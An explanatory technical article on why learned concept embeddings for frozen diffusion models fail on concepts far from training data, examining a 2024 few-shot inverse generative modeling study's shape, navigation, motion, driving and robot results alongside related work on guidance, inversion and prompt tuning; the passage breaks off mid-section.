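# Why learned concept representations fail on concepts far from their training data

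## Concept embeddings, inversion and distance from the training data

A generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples of some kind of data, such as photographs, speech or movements for a robot arm, and produces new examples of that kind. A conditional generative model also takes an input that specifies what to produce. This input usually starts as text, which an encoder turns into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector is called a concept embedding, and it represents a concept such as "cat" or "left of the lamp" in the generator's input.

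People often want a network to represent a concept that its training data lacked, and have only a handful of examples. Retraining the whole network for each new concept takes a lot of computation, and adjusting it on a few examples tends to damage its existing abilities. A method that needs less computation keeps the network fixed and searches for a new vector, or a weighted combination of several, that makes the network reproduce the examples. This works well for many concepts but badly for others. Some failures come from the training data, which may contain nothing like the concept. Others come from the search, the way of combining vectors, or the way of scoring the result.

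*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) uses a toy world in which a circle, a triangle and a square lie on a plane, with their centres in a 5-by-5-unit area. Seven numbers describe each shape (two for position, one for size, one for angle and three for type), so 21 numbers describe an arrangement. Each training example comes with a description of one pair of shapes, such as "triangle right of square" or "circle above square". Shape A is right of shape B if A's centre is further right and the two centres differ in height by no more than A's radius. "Above" follows the same rule with the axes swapped. Two relations and six ordered pairs give twelve training concepts.

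### How a diffusion model generates data

Most of the generators in this field are diffusion models, which produce data by removing noise. Training starts from a clean example x₀, say one arrangement of the shapes. The training program draws random Gaussian noise ε and mixes the two:

xₜ = aₜx₀ + σₜε

Here t is the noise level, aₜ scales the example, and σₜ scales the noise added to it. Low noise shifts the shapes slightly, while high noise leaves almost no trace of the arrangement in the 21 numbers. A network called the denoiser takes xₜ, t and the concept embedding c, and predicts the noise ε. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error of that prediction. To generate a new example, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the denoiser and removes a little of the predicted noise, often for dozens or hundreds of steps.

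Predicting noise is equivalent to estimating the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density and points towards more probable data. Many clean examples could have led to the same noisy xₜ, so the prediction with the least squared error is the average noise over all of them. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves that this average, divided by −σₜ, equals the score of the noisy data. Suppose the data consist of a single number, 2, and noise with σ = 1 and a = 1 has produced the observation 3. The noise was +1 and the score is −1, which points back towards 2. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same identity as a single step along the score, with step size σ², that reaches the average clean example, up to a rescaling. In this example, the step gives 3 + 1 × (−1) = 2.

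Scores are gradients of log probability densities, so adding two scores corresponds to multiplying the two densities. The arithmetic on denoiser outputs in the rest of the method relies on this.

### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser with a concept embedding as input may still follow that embedding too weakly. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition at random with an empty one, written ∅, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without a concept. During sampling they combined the two predictions. With ε̂ for the denoiser's output, the rule is

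guided prediction = ε̂(xₜ, ∅) + ω[ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ, ∅)]

The bracket holds the change that the concept makes to the prediction, and the composition weight ω multiplies that change. (ω is separate from the network's parameters, which many papers also call "weights".) If the unconditional prediction for one coordinate is 0.2 and the conditional prediction is 0.5, then with ω = 0 the result is 0.2 and the concept has no effect. With ω = 1 the result is 0.5, the ordinary conditional prediction. With ω = 1.8 it is 0.2 + 1.8 × 0.3 = 0.74, which is past the conditional prediction. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes this as moving actively away from the unconditional prediction.

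Ho and Salimans measured the effect of the overshoot on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For images of 128 by 128 pixels and 256 sampling steps, raising ω from 1 to 1.8 (their w equals ω − 1) increased the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier can label the images confidently, from about 82 to 268. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated and real images as whole populations, and lower values mean a closer match. It fell from 7.27 at ω = 1 to 2.43 at ω = 1.3, then rose to 5.74 at ω = 1.8. Stronger guidance made the images easier to recognise but less varied.

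The target density of guidance is p(x)·[p(x | c)/p(x)]^ω, which favours data that the concept makes more likely. Lu points out that for ω above 1 the sampler does not reproduce this density exactly, even with perfect scores, because raising the density ratio to a power at each noise level is not the same as raising it on the clean data and then adding noise. Values of ω far outside the usual range distort the distribution much more.

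### Inversion

Guidance requires an embedding for the concept, and inversion finds one when no existing word describes the concept well enough. The term comes from earlier work on image generators, where it meant recovering the internal vector that recreates a given picture. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) applied inversion to concepts in *An Image is Worth One Word*. Given three to five photographs of a concept, such as a particular teapot, they searched for a single word embedding that made a text-to-image model reproduce them. The model was frozen, meaning that all 1.4 billion of its parameters stayed fixed.

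The search reuses the training procedure with one change:

1. Take one of the example images, add noise at a random level, and put the current embedding into a neutral sentence such as "A photo of …".
2. Run the frozen denoiser and measure the squared error of its noise prediction.
3. Compute how that error would change with each number in the embedding, and move the embedding a small step in the direction that reduces it.

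Gal and colleagues started from the embedding of a rough description of the object, such as "cat" or "sculpture", and optimised it for 5,000 steps. They fitted a single vector to photographs of the object in varied settings, which favours what the photographs share over what differs between them. The new vector can then be used like a word in a prompt. If the object is a teapot, for example, a user can request it on a beach or in an oil painting.

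The few-shot study with the shapes applies the same idea to arrangements and movements. It defines the learned concept as the embedding under which the frozen generator assigns the demonstrations the highest likelihood. In practice, it minimises the denoising error, as Gal and colleagues did. Keeping the generator frozen makes the method appealing but also limits it, because inversion can only select from the generator's range, the set of outputs or output distributions it can produce for some input. *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* explicitly states the resulting assumption that "learned concepts lie within the landscape of training concepts".

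### Several concepts at once

One embedding may be too little for a concept with several parts. Since scores add, the guidance formula extends to K concepts, each with its own composition weight:

prediction = ε̂(xₜ, ∅) + Σₖ ωₖ[ε̂(xₜ, cₖ) − ε̂(xₜ, ∅)]

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) derived this sum in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* by multiplying the probabilities of the separate concepts, assuming that the concepts are independent given the image x. When K = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance. If c₁ is "triangle right of square" and c₂ is "circle above square", each bracket pushes the shapes towards one of the relations, and the sum should produce an arrangement that satisfies both.

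In that work the user names the concepts and picks the weights. A year later, in *Unsupervised Compositional Concepts Discovery with Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2023) instead learned the concept embeddings and weights from unlabelled images. They kept the model frozen and used gradient descent to find K embeddings shared across the images and a separate set of weights for each image. They required each image's weights to sum to 1. The unconditional prediction has the coefficient 1 − Σₖ ωₖ in the formula, so this constraint removes it and leaves only the concept predictions. Without the constraint, two concepts with ω = 1.2 each give the unconditional prediction a coefficient of −1.4. The shapes study adopted the joint search over embeddings and weights without the constraint, and also tried fixed weights between 1.2 and 1.8.

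### Three kinds of novelty

"New" can mean several things for such a system, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

The mildest departure from the training data is a new starting state. Suppose the generator also receives the shapes' starting layout and has to move the triangle to the right of the square. Even if the training data doesn't include that layout, the concept is still familiar.

An unseen combination pairs concept values that each occurred in training but never together. "Triangle right of square and circle above square" is an unseen combination because every training description mentions only one relation. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) formally defines it as a pair (x, y) that has probability zero in the data even though x and y each have positive probability. Every such pair lies inside the grid formed by the values that did occur, but it is not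 necessarily easy for a model to handle. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies prediction problems in which each training example has one active factor and the test examples have several, such as predicting the effect of a drug mixture from tests of single drugs. Standard neural-network methods struggle on these problems.

An unseen concept value is one that occurs in no training example. The shapes study includes one called "circle", in which the three shapes sit at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1.67. No mixture of the twelve descriptions describes this arrangement. When a concept is a quantity, a missing value can lie between known values or beyond them. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) tests these cases separately, and in one of its extrapolation tests the training set lacks every image whose object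 is beyond a certain horizontal position. "Circle" is harder to classify as either case, because "right of" and "above" are not points on a scale that could be extended to reach it.

Whether a concept counts as an unseen combination or an unseen value depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. The same study introduces "square diagonal to triangle" as a new concept, and the phrase is absent from training. But the study defines it as the square being above and to the right of the triangle, with both centres on the line y = x, which combines two familiar relations with one extra condition.

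### Why "far" has no single measure

One would expect inversion to get worse as a concept gets further from the training data. Testing this requires a measure of distance, and the obvious measures give conflicting results.

If distance is measured between data points, a single example of a new concept can coincide with the training data. For example, a circle at (2.5, 4.17), a square at (1.05, 1.67) and a triangle at (3.95, 1.67) lie at equal intervals on a circle of the required radius, so they are a correct instance of "circle". They are also a correct instance of the training relation "triangle right of square" if the third shape can be anywhere. The study screened its demonstrations for unintended training relations of this kind.

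Comparing whole distributions avoids the coincidence but requires choosing a distance measure. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. "Circle" requires exact spacing, which randomly placed shapes satisfy with probability zero, so its total variation distance from every training concept is 1, the maximum. The same is true of "diagonal", which requires an exact line, so total variation cannot rank the two. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, can reflect that two distributions nearly coincide. Lu gives the simplest example, in which one distribution has all its probability at 0 and the other has all of it at a nearby point ε. Total variation is 1 however small ε becomes, while the Wasserstein distance is ε.

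Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, listed the nearest neighbours of the word "apple" in a text encoder's embedding space. By angle, they were "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". By straight-line distance, they were unrelated fragments such as "altrin" and "heartnews". The difference matters for inversion because the embeddings it finds often have lengths above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary words. Such an embedding can point in a sensible direction and still lie some fifty times further from the origin than any input the encoder received in training.

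A well-organised input space also does not guarantee that a network can produce the right outputs. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a blurred spot at a given position, with the two coordinates as separate, clean inputs. Standard architectures still failed in regions of the plane left out of training. They had memorised patterns and superimposed them instead of learning to use each coordinate separately.

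Users usually care about the distance between rules, that is, whether "equal intervals on a circle" follows from anything in "right of" and "above". No formula in this literature measures that distance, and closeness in embedding space is a poor substitute. In the shapes study's plot of learned and training embeddings, those for new concepts lay relatively close to familiar descriptions, even though fewer than half of the arrangements generated for "circle" were correct. The plot is weak evidence of how far apart the vectors are, because it used t-SNE, a projection to two dimensions that preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

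## An experiment with two sharp drops in accuracy

Aviv Netanyahu and six colleagues at MIT, Harvard and Johns Hopkins published *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* in November 2024. They tested inversion in five domains and reported mostly successes, but accuracy dropped sharply on two of the shape arrangements. One was a concept unlike anything in the training data, and for the other, the search chose the composition weights without constraints. Shapes are the best of the five domains for examining such failures because a short program can check every arrangement against a written rule.

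The training set had about 11,000 arrangements, each with a label naming one of the twelve relations between two shapes. A text encoder called T5 produced the concept embeddings, and the training program emptied the condition 10% of the time for classifier-free guidance. The team then froze the network and tried three groups of new tasks:

- Five combinations of two training relations, such as "square right of circle and triangle above circle".
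- Five concepts that no training label described, namely "circle" and four diagonals, such as "square diagonal to triangle".
- "Square diagonal to triangle" together with one of five training relations.

For each concept in the first two groups, the search used five demonstrations and no description. It started from random embeddings, with every number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and looked for two embeddings whose weighted sum reproduced the demonstrations. The frozen generator then produced 50 arrangements for the concept, and a program counted the correct ones. The third group needed no new search because the team only had to add the training relation's term to the sum for "diagonal".

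When the search also learned the composition weights, using two embeddings instead of one raised average accuracy from 0.28 to 0.75 on the combinations and from 0.49 to 0.77 on the new concepts.

### The two low scores

"Circle" scored 0.44 (22 correct arrangements out of 50), while the five new concepts averaged 0.82 ± 0.09, where the second number is the standard error across concepts. "Square right of circle and triangle above circle" scored 0.32 (16 out of 50), while the five combinations averaged 0.75 ± 0.11.

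Netanyahu and colleagues explained the two drops differently. They thought the low score for "circle" was "most likely" due to the concept "lying far out of the training distribution", but they did not measure how far it lies from the training data. They wrote that the other low score "may arise from the combined concept-weight optimization process", since without regularisation the weights "may converge to 0 or diverge". They did not publish the weights that the search found for the failed combination.

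Both comparisons understate the drop because each mean includes the failure. The five concepts have a mean of 0.82, so their scores add up to 4.10. Without the 0.44, the other four add up to 3.66 and average about 0.92. The same calculation gives about 0.86 for the other four combinations. The drops are therefore about 0.48 and 0.54, not the 0.38 and 0.43 calculated from the published means.

The standard errors also come almost entirely from the two failures. If the other four new concepts had all scored 0.92, the 0.44 alone would produce a standard error of a little over 0.09. For the combinations, the 0.32 alone would produce 0.11. Both figures are close to the published values, so the remaining scores in each group must be fairly close together.

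Chance in drawing the samples cannot account for either gap. With 50 samples, the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/50), which is about 0.07 for both failures. The 95% range is therefore roughly 0.30 to 0.58 for "circle" and 0.19 to 0.45 for the combination. But this calculation leaves out variation in the learned embeddings. All 50 arrangements of a concept came from the same embeddings, and a second search or five different demonstrations might have produced better or worse ones.

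### What the "circle" score measures

The centres in a correct "circle" are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of about 2.9 units. The scoring program used a weaker rule, checking only that the centres lay on a circle with a radius within 0.3 of the required 1.67. Any three points that are not in a line lie on exactly one circle, so this rule tests the radius but not the spacing. For example, centres at (1, 1), (1, 3) and (3.7, 1) form a right-angled triangle with sides of 2, 2.7 and about 3.4. The circle through them has a radius of 1.68, so they pass, although a person shown the five demonstrations would not accept them as another example. Some of the 22 successes may be arrangements like this.

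The test for "circle" is also stricter because its margin of 0.3 did not grow with the shapes. For "right of", the scoring program let the two centres differ in height by up to twice the radius of the larger shape, a looser limit than in the training data. Radii in the training data ran from 0.3 to 1, so for shapes of these sizes the margin is between 0.6 and 2 units on a plane 5 units wide. "Diagonal" had the same margin on either side of the line y = x.

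How much this matters depends on the kind of error. An arrangement with perfectly equal spacing fails if it is 20% too large, but one with two shapes exactly right passes even if the third is 0.8 units too far from them. The 0.44 for "circle" and the 0.92 for the diagonals therefore can't be compared directly, and it isn't clear whether equally strict tests would narrow or widen the gap. The pass rate for randomly placed shapes would help in judging both numbers, but the study does not give it.

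### Why "circle" is harder than "diagonal"

Even with a perfect test, "circle" would probably be harder. The training relations fix the direction from one shape to another but allow any distance between them. "Circle" fixes all three distances, and the whole arrangement can be rotated.

"Circle" also involves three shapes at once. Each training label described a single pair, so the denoiser could do well by placing two shapes in relation to each other and putting the third wherever there was room. In a correct "circle", once two shapes are in place, only two positions remain for the third. "Diagonal", by contrast, is still a relation between two shapes, and it is close to a blend of "right of" and "above".

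Four of the five "new concepts" are the same diagonal relation applied to different pairs of shapes, so the experiment in effect compares one new relation that worked with one that did not. The result fits the explanation that accuracy falls with distance from the training data, but two relations are too few to establish it. Besides its distance from the training data, "circle" differs from "diagonal" in three ways. It involves a different number of shapes, it fixes distances, and the program scored it differently.

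Unconstrained composition weights do not explain the 0.44. According to the appendix, Netanyahu and colleagues fixed both weights at 1.2 in the runs that gave the mean of 0.82, so the weights could not shrink to zero or grow without limit. Two explanations remain. The generator may be unable to produce the arrangement reliably from any embedding, or a suitable embedding may exist that the search missed.

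Distance from the training data is a less natural explanation for the failed combination, because both of its relations were in that data and the other four combinations are just as new. Its accuracy of 0.32 comes from the runs with learned weights, as the team's explanation requires. When the weights were fixed at 1.2, the mean accuracy for all five combinations was 0.90.

### Results in the other domains

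The other four domains involve movement. In these, the generator produces a sequence of future states, and in most tests a separate planner turns the states into actions. None has a failure as clear-cut as "circle", but they show roughly how well the method works on less artificial tasks.

In the navigation task, an agent has to move to one of two objects. The roughly 900 training examples described the target by a single attribute. "Go to red object" and "go to yellow object" used cones and spheres, while "go to bowl" and "go to cube" used purple and green objects. The new concepts combined a colour and a shape, as in "go to red bowl". After five demonstrations, the agent's accuracy from new starting positions was 0.73 ± 0.07.

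A score of 0.73 is compatible with learning only half of the concept, because the second object always shared either the colour or the shape of the target. Suppose the target was a red bowl and the search had picked up only "red". The agent would go to the red bowl when the other object was a green bowl, but would have to guess when it was a red cone. If the two cases were equally common, the agent would be right 75% of the time.

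For human movement, the team trained on 2,210 motion-capture recordings and left out three actions: jumping jacks, chopping wood and the breaststroke. The search received two or three demonstrations of each. Five volunteers then judged whether the generated movements matched the name of the action. They accepted the new actions from new starting poses 80% of the time, compared with 100% for the training actions. With five people and three actions, 80% is 12 of 15 judgements. The team described the movements its method generated as noisy, although they covered a wider range of motion than those from other methods.

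Driving was much harder. *Few-Shot Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024), the project page for the study, lists 200 training demonstrations of driving on a highway, taking an exit, merging and turning left at an intersection. The new concept was taking the second exit at a roundabout. After five demonstrations, the car completed the crossing in 24% of 50 trials and crashed in 32%, even though the planner simulated each possible action one step ahead and avoided those that led immediately to a collision.

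The last domain used a real robot arm. Its 214 training demonstrations included pushing a green circle to an orange triangle on the table, and picking up the circle and placing it on a book. In the new task, the robot had to push the circle to the triangle while both were on the book. Each condition had 20 trials. With embeddings learned from ten demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 90% of trials on the familiar pushing task and 55% on the new one. With the old embedding for pushing on the table, it succeeded in only 15% of trials on the new task and often pushed the book instead of the circle.

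The learned embeddings helped the robot a great deal, but it still performed much worse than on the familiar task. Pushing and raised surfaces had both occurred in training, which makes this task closer to an unseen combination than to a case like "circle". With 20 trials, the standard error on the 55% is about 11 percentage points, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

### Comparison with other methods

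Netanyahu and colleagues compared their method with four others. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy demonstrations by predicting the next state from the current one and a concept embedding. A variational autoencoder, trained here without concept labels, compresses each movement or arrangement into a vector and learns to rebuild it from that vector. In-context learning trains a network to take demonstrations as part of its input and continue in the same manner, so it needs no search for a new concept. The language method gives the diffusion model a written description of the new concept instead of demonstrations.

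| Method | Shapes, new concepts | Navigation, new starting positions | Roundabout completed | Roundabout crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion of the diffusion model | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 24% | 32% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.67 ± 0.15 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 4% | 64% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 24% | 48% |
| In-context learning | not tested | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0% | 16% |
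| Language description | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.07 | not tested | not tested |

Two of these competing methods, behaviour cloning and the autoencoder, also learned the new concepts by inversion, so the comparison tests the kind of generator more than it tests inversion itself.

The diffusion model's lead is also smaller in some tests than the averages suggest. Its advantage over behaviour cloning on the new shape concepts is 0.15, less than the combined standard error of about 0.17. On the roundabout, it ties with the autoencoder on completed crossings but crashes less. The team also tried five settings of the composition weights and reported the best one for each domain. At the worst setting, the model's accuracy on the new shape concepts was 0.61, lower than behaviour cloning's.

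The language results are the most useful for understanding the failures, because the generator is the same network throughout and only the embedding differs. Written descriptions of the new concepts, such as "circle triangle and square in a circle of radius 1.67" for "circle", gave a mean accuracy of 0.20. Joining two training descriptions with "and" also gave 0.20, even though the network had learned both halves. Inversion raised these figures to 0.82 and 0.90 without changing the network's parameters, so most of the failure under the written descriptions came from the embedding.

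For human movement, the same approach produced a figure that drifted into walking, one of the training actions. In navigation, where "go to red bowl" closely resembles the training sentences, the gap was only 0.10 (0.63 against 0.73).

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

No other group appears to have repeated the shapes experiment. In the reproducibility checklist for *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling*, the team said it had not released its code with the paper but planned to do so soon. The MIT doctoral thesis *Methods for Generalization Under Distribution Shift* presents the method again. The 0.44 and the 0.32 therefore still come from one set of runs. Three later papers are somewhat relevant to interpreting these figures, although none tests the same two concepts.

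*Compositional Scene Understanding through Inverse Generative Modeling* (Wang, Dauwels and Du, 2025) is the closest work. Yilun Du also co-wrote the shapes study. The method used inversion to find the objects in an image, searching for the set of coordinates under which a diffusion model best explained the image. The training images showed three to five simple objects. The hardest test images showed six to eight, with unfamiliar shapes, textures and backgrounds. The method added the predictions for the separate objects with equal weight, so it had no composition weights that could be wrong.

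Wang and colleagues warned that gradient descent on continuous concepts easily gets stuck in a local minimum, a solution that small steps cannot improve even though better ones exist elsewhere. To avoid this, they started the search from several random points, dropped the unpromising ones along the way and kept the result with the lowest denoising error. This raised the share of objects found from 68.0% to 85.3% on the unfamiliar images and from 72.8% to 94.7% on familiar ones.

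The trained network was the same with one start and with several, so the 17-point gain on unfamiliar images came entirely from better searching. A gap of about 9 points between familiar and unfamiliar images remained. Finding coordinates is a different problem from learning "circle", where the embeddings have many more dimensions, but the result suggests that a low score after a single search may not be due entirely to the training data. The shapes study describes random starting embeddings and mentions no restarts. Repeating the search for "circle" from perhaps twenty starting points would take little compute and would show how much of the 0.44 is due to the search.

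*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) reports a similar failure on combinations in robotics. The paper studied π₀, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The model could put cream cheese in a bowl and put the bowl on top of a cabinet, but it failed to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. Li built 20 tasks of this kind, in which the training data included the grasp and the destination but never the path from one to the other. π₀ succeeded in 9% of attempts. Three other models succeeded in less than 21%, despite scoring about 95% on the standard tasks.

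Li then recorded the model's internal activity at the words of the instruction while it processed 20 demonstrations of each known task, and averaged each task's recordings into one set of vectors. During a new task, he blended the vectors of two known tasks, shifting gradually from the first to the second. This raised the success rate from 9% to 83% with no further training. The model evidently had the skills but could not combine them on its own. Similarly, the shapes generator handled two relations well with learned embeddings but badly with a sentence joining them. Li's technique would not transfer directly to the shapes, because it moves from one skill to the next over time, whereas "square right of circle" and "triangle above circle" have to hold at the same moment.

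Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, studied concepts that lie entirely outside the training data. They built on a different method, published by Netanyahu and others in 2023, in which a network learns how one known case turns into another. Suppose the training data include cannon shots at speeds from 30 to 60, and the target speed is 65. An ordinary network's predictions tend to level off at the edge of the training data. Their network starts from the known trajectory at 60 and applies a change of +5, which it has learned from pairs of training shots. Because the training data cover both the starting point and the change, the network's task is to combine them in a new way.

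This requires a known task that is related to the new one by a familiar change, and Ousherovitch and Wang say that their method does not work for arbitrary new tasks. The shapes training data included no circles, only pairs of shapes beside or above each other, and it is hard to see which of those could serve as the starting point for a circle of radius 1.67. That circle would be a natural candidate for this approach if the data had included circles with radii of 1.2 and 1.4.

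## What an embedding can and cannot make a frozen model do

Inversion returns the closest match it finds in the generator's range, so it can fail on a concept such as "circle" because the range contains no good match or because the search misses one. The examples can also cause the failure, since five of them may fit several concepts equally well.

A short calculation separates the three. Let L(c) be the average denoising error of an embedding c on fresh examples of the concept, and let L₀ be the error of an ideal denoiser for that concept. Write c_best for the embedding with the lowest L, c_fit for the one with the lowest error on the five demonstrations, and c_found for the one that the search returns. Then

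L(c_found) − L₀ = [L(c_best) − L₀] + [L(c_fit) − L(c_best)] + [L(c_found) − L(c_fit)]

The inner terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The bracket with L₀ is the representation error, which no embedding can remove. The middle bracket is the error from choosing an embedding based on five demonstrations. If the circle happens to be the top shape in all five, for example, the search cannot distinguish this coincidence from part of the concept. The last bracket is the error from imperfect optimisation. It can be negative, because a search that stops early may avoid fitting such coincidences. A longer search changes only the last bracket, and more demonstrations help mainly with the middle one.

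### A bound on the error

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, proved a bound with the same structure for an older kind of generator. Their generator G turns a short list of k numbers, z, into an image with n numbers. The task is to recover an unknown image x\* from m measurements, where m is smaller than n. Each measurement is a random weighted sum of the image's pixels plus noise, so y = Ax\* + η. The method uses gradient descent to search for the z whose image would give the same measurements.

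Suppose G is a network with d layers and ReLU activations (a standard choice that sets negative values to zero), and m is at least of the order of k·d·log n. Then, with a probability that quickly approaches 1 as m grows, the result ẑ of the search satisfies

‖G(ẑ) − x\*‖ ≤ 6 min_z ‖G(z) − x\*‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ε

The double bars denote the length of a vector. The term 3‖η‖ comes from noise in the measurements, and 2ε comes from the search, where ε is the gap between the mismatch the search reached and the lowest mismatch possible. Better optimisation can bring ε to zero, but it cannot reduce the term with the factor 6, because that term contains the distance from x\* to the nearest image in the generator's range, which depends only on the generator and the target.

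The recovered image is itself in the range, so the error is at least the target's distance from the range. With no noise and a perfect search, a target at distance 0.5 therefore gives an error between 0.5 and 3, where 3 is the worst case allowed by the factor of 6.

For any smooth generator, Bora and colleagues proved a similar bound with an extra term, 2δ, and a limit on the length of z. The extra term covers behaviour at scales too fine for the measurements to control. *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models* (2019) showed that a term like this is unavoidable when nothing is known about the generator except that it is smooth. The term matters little in practice because the number of measurements needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

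Bora and colleagues also measured which kind of error was largest, using one generator of handwritten digits (k = 20, n = 784) and one of celebrity faces (k = 100, n = 12,288). When the generator had itself produced the target image, the search recovered it almost perfectly from few measurements. For real test images, they removed the measurement error by giving the search every pixel, and the remaining error per pixel was 0.005 for digits and 0.020 for faces. With only 100 measurements for digits and 500 for faces, the total errors were 0.009 and 0.028, so the generators' limited range accounted for more than half of the error on digits and about 70% on faces. This estimate assumes that the search works as well on real images as on generated ones. If it works less well, some of the 0.005 and the 0.020 is optimisation error.

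Another sign of representation error is that more data stops helping. On digits, the method did as well with 25 measurements as Lasso, a standard technique that uses no trained generator, did with 400. But it stopped improving beyond 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook it somewhere above 500.

The bound concerns partial measurements of one fixed image, so it does not apply directly to concept learning, where inversion of a diffusion model receives complete examples and has to match a whole distribution. But the same test can be used for concept learning. If accuracy stopped rising with more demonstrations and restarts, the generator's limited range would be the likely cause.

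### How much one vector can express

A single input vector can make a frozen model produce a wide range of outputs. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze several language models and, for each text, searched for one input vector that would make the model reproduce it. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, reproduced up to 1,568 tokens (words or pieces of words) of natural text from one vector with at least 99% accuracy. For random words the limit was 792 tokens. The vector supplied a similar amount of information in both cases, about 4,900 and 4,500 bits, and the rest of the natural text came from what the model had already learned about English.

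The limit depended heavily on the frozen model. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, reproduced only 80 tokens of natural text. Adding vectors raised the limit almost in proportion. A 1-billion-parameter model reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16.

Storage capacity alone is a poor guide to which concepts an embedding can express, because a vector that makes a model replay a fixed sequence need not help it produce anything new. The rule for "circle" is tiny compared with that capacity, since it fits in a sentence and five demonstrations of it contain only 105 numbers. But an embedding that can store the text of the rule may still not enable the model to apply it.

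In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) built a much simpler case in which the obstacle is easy to see. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence used a coin whose probability of heads was drawn at random between 0 and 1, so a good predictor had to estimate that probability from the flips so far. They then froze the networks and searched for six input vectors to place before a new sequence.

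For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the learned vectors made the network's predictions optimal. In the harder task, each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. None of the learned vectors gave optimal predictions on this task. Using 25 vectors instead of six did not solve the problem, but changing the network's parameters did.

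This happens because the networks learned the best strategy for their training data, which is Bayesian inference over all possible coins. Under this strategy, more flips concentrate the estimate around a single value. After three heads and one tail, it gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.67 for another head. If the only possible coins were a 20% coin and an 80% coin, the correct probability would be 0.76, because those flips make the 80% coin sixteen times as likely as the other. Extra flips at the start can move the estimate or narrow it, but they cannot split it into two peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 with nothing in between.

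Training included coins of both kinds, so the mixture is an unseen combination of familiar values, but the frozen model still could not be made to match it. The theory covers only prefixes made of real flips. The learned vectors could contain any numbers, so the evidence that they fail is experimental.

Genewein and colleagues also found that learned vectors brought an untrained transformer, with random parameters, close to the best possible predictions on the two-coin task. The predictions stayed that good for the 50 flips used in the search, then quickly got worse. What learned vectors can make a frozen network do therefore depends on the computations available in the network as well as the concepts in its training data.

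The theoretical results fit this view. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that some sufficiently strong transformer can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right learned prompt. It also constructs datasets that a given single transformer layer cannot memorise with a prompt of any length. The first theorem is about a transformer chosen for the purpose, while someone using inversion has to work with whichever model is available.

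### Matching the examples or following the prompt

People want to use a learned concept to reproduce the examples and to put the concept in new settings. The literature calls the second ability editability. An embedding can be good at one and bad at the other.

Gal and colleagues described this trade-off for text-to-image models in 2022, following similar findings for earlier image generators. They measured reconstruction and editability with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a common space. For reconstruction, they generated 64 images of each concept from a plain prompt and compared them with the user's photographs. For editability, they used prompts that placed the concept on the moon or in an oil painting, for example, and compared the images with the prompt minus the word for the concept.

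Embeddings that stayed close to real words were easy to edit but missed details of the object, while those that moved far away reproduced it better but followed the prompt much worse. Either penalizing distance from a related word such as "cat" or lowering the learning rate kept the embedding close. With two or three vectors per concept, the results resembled the object about as well as with one but were considerably harder to edit. Two surveys with 600 responses each showed the same trade-off.

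Gal and colleagues also found that the method tended to capture an object's general character but could struggle with its precise shape. Their CLIP-based reconstruction scores probably understate this problem, because CLIP is not very sensitive to shape. They also failed to get the model to place two learned concepts side by side. Both weaknesses matter more for arrangements of shapes than for pictures of teapots, because an arrangement is defined by its exact geometry.

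A year later, in *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization*, Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues (2023) enlarged the search space while keeping the generator frozen. Instead of one vector, they trained a small network that produces a different vector for each denoising step and for each of 16 layers in the denoiser. In a survey, 35 people rated likeness and prompt-following together on a scale from 1 to 5. This method scored 3.97 and the original one 2.77.

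They also noticed that the small network's output could drift far from the text encoder's usual input vectors, so they rescaled each vector to the length of the embedding of a related word, such as "teapot". This improved editability a lot without harming reconstruction. They did not explain why length mattered so much.

### Why very long embeddings ignore the rest of the prompt

Kim and colleagues offered an explanation in December 2025. The overlong embeddings mentioned earlier, with lengths above 20 instead of about 0.4, fail for a different reason than limited range. The search has left the region of inputs familiar to the model, so the model is not guaranteed to handle such a vector sensibly.

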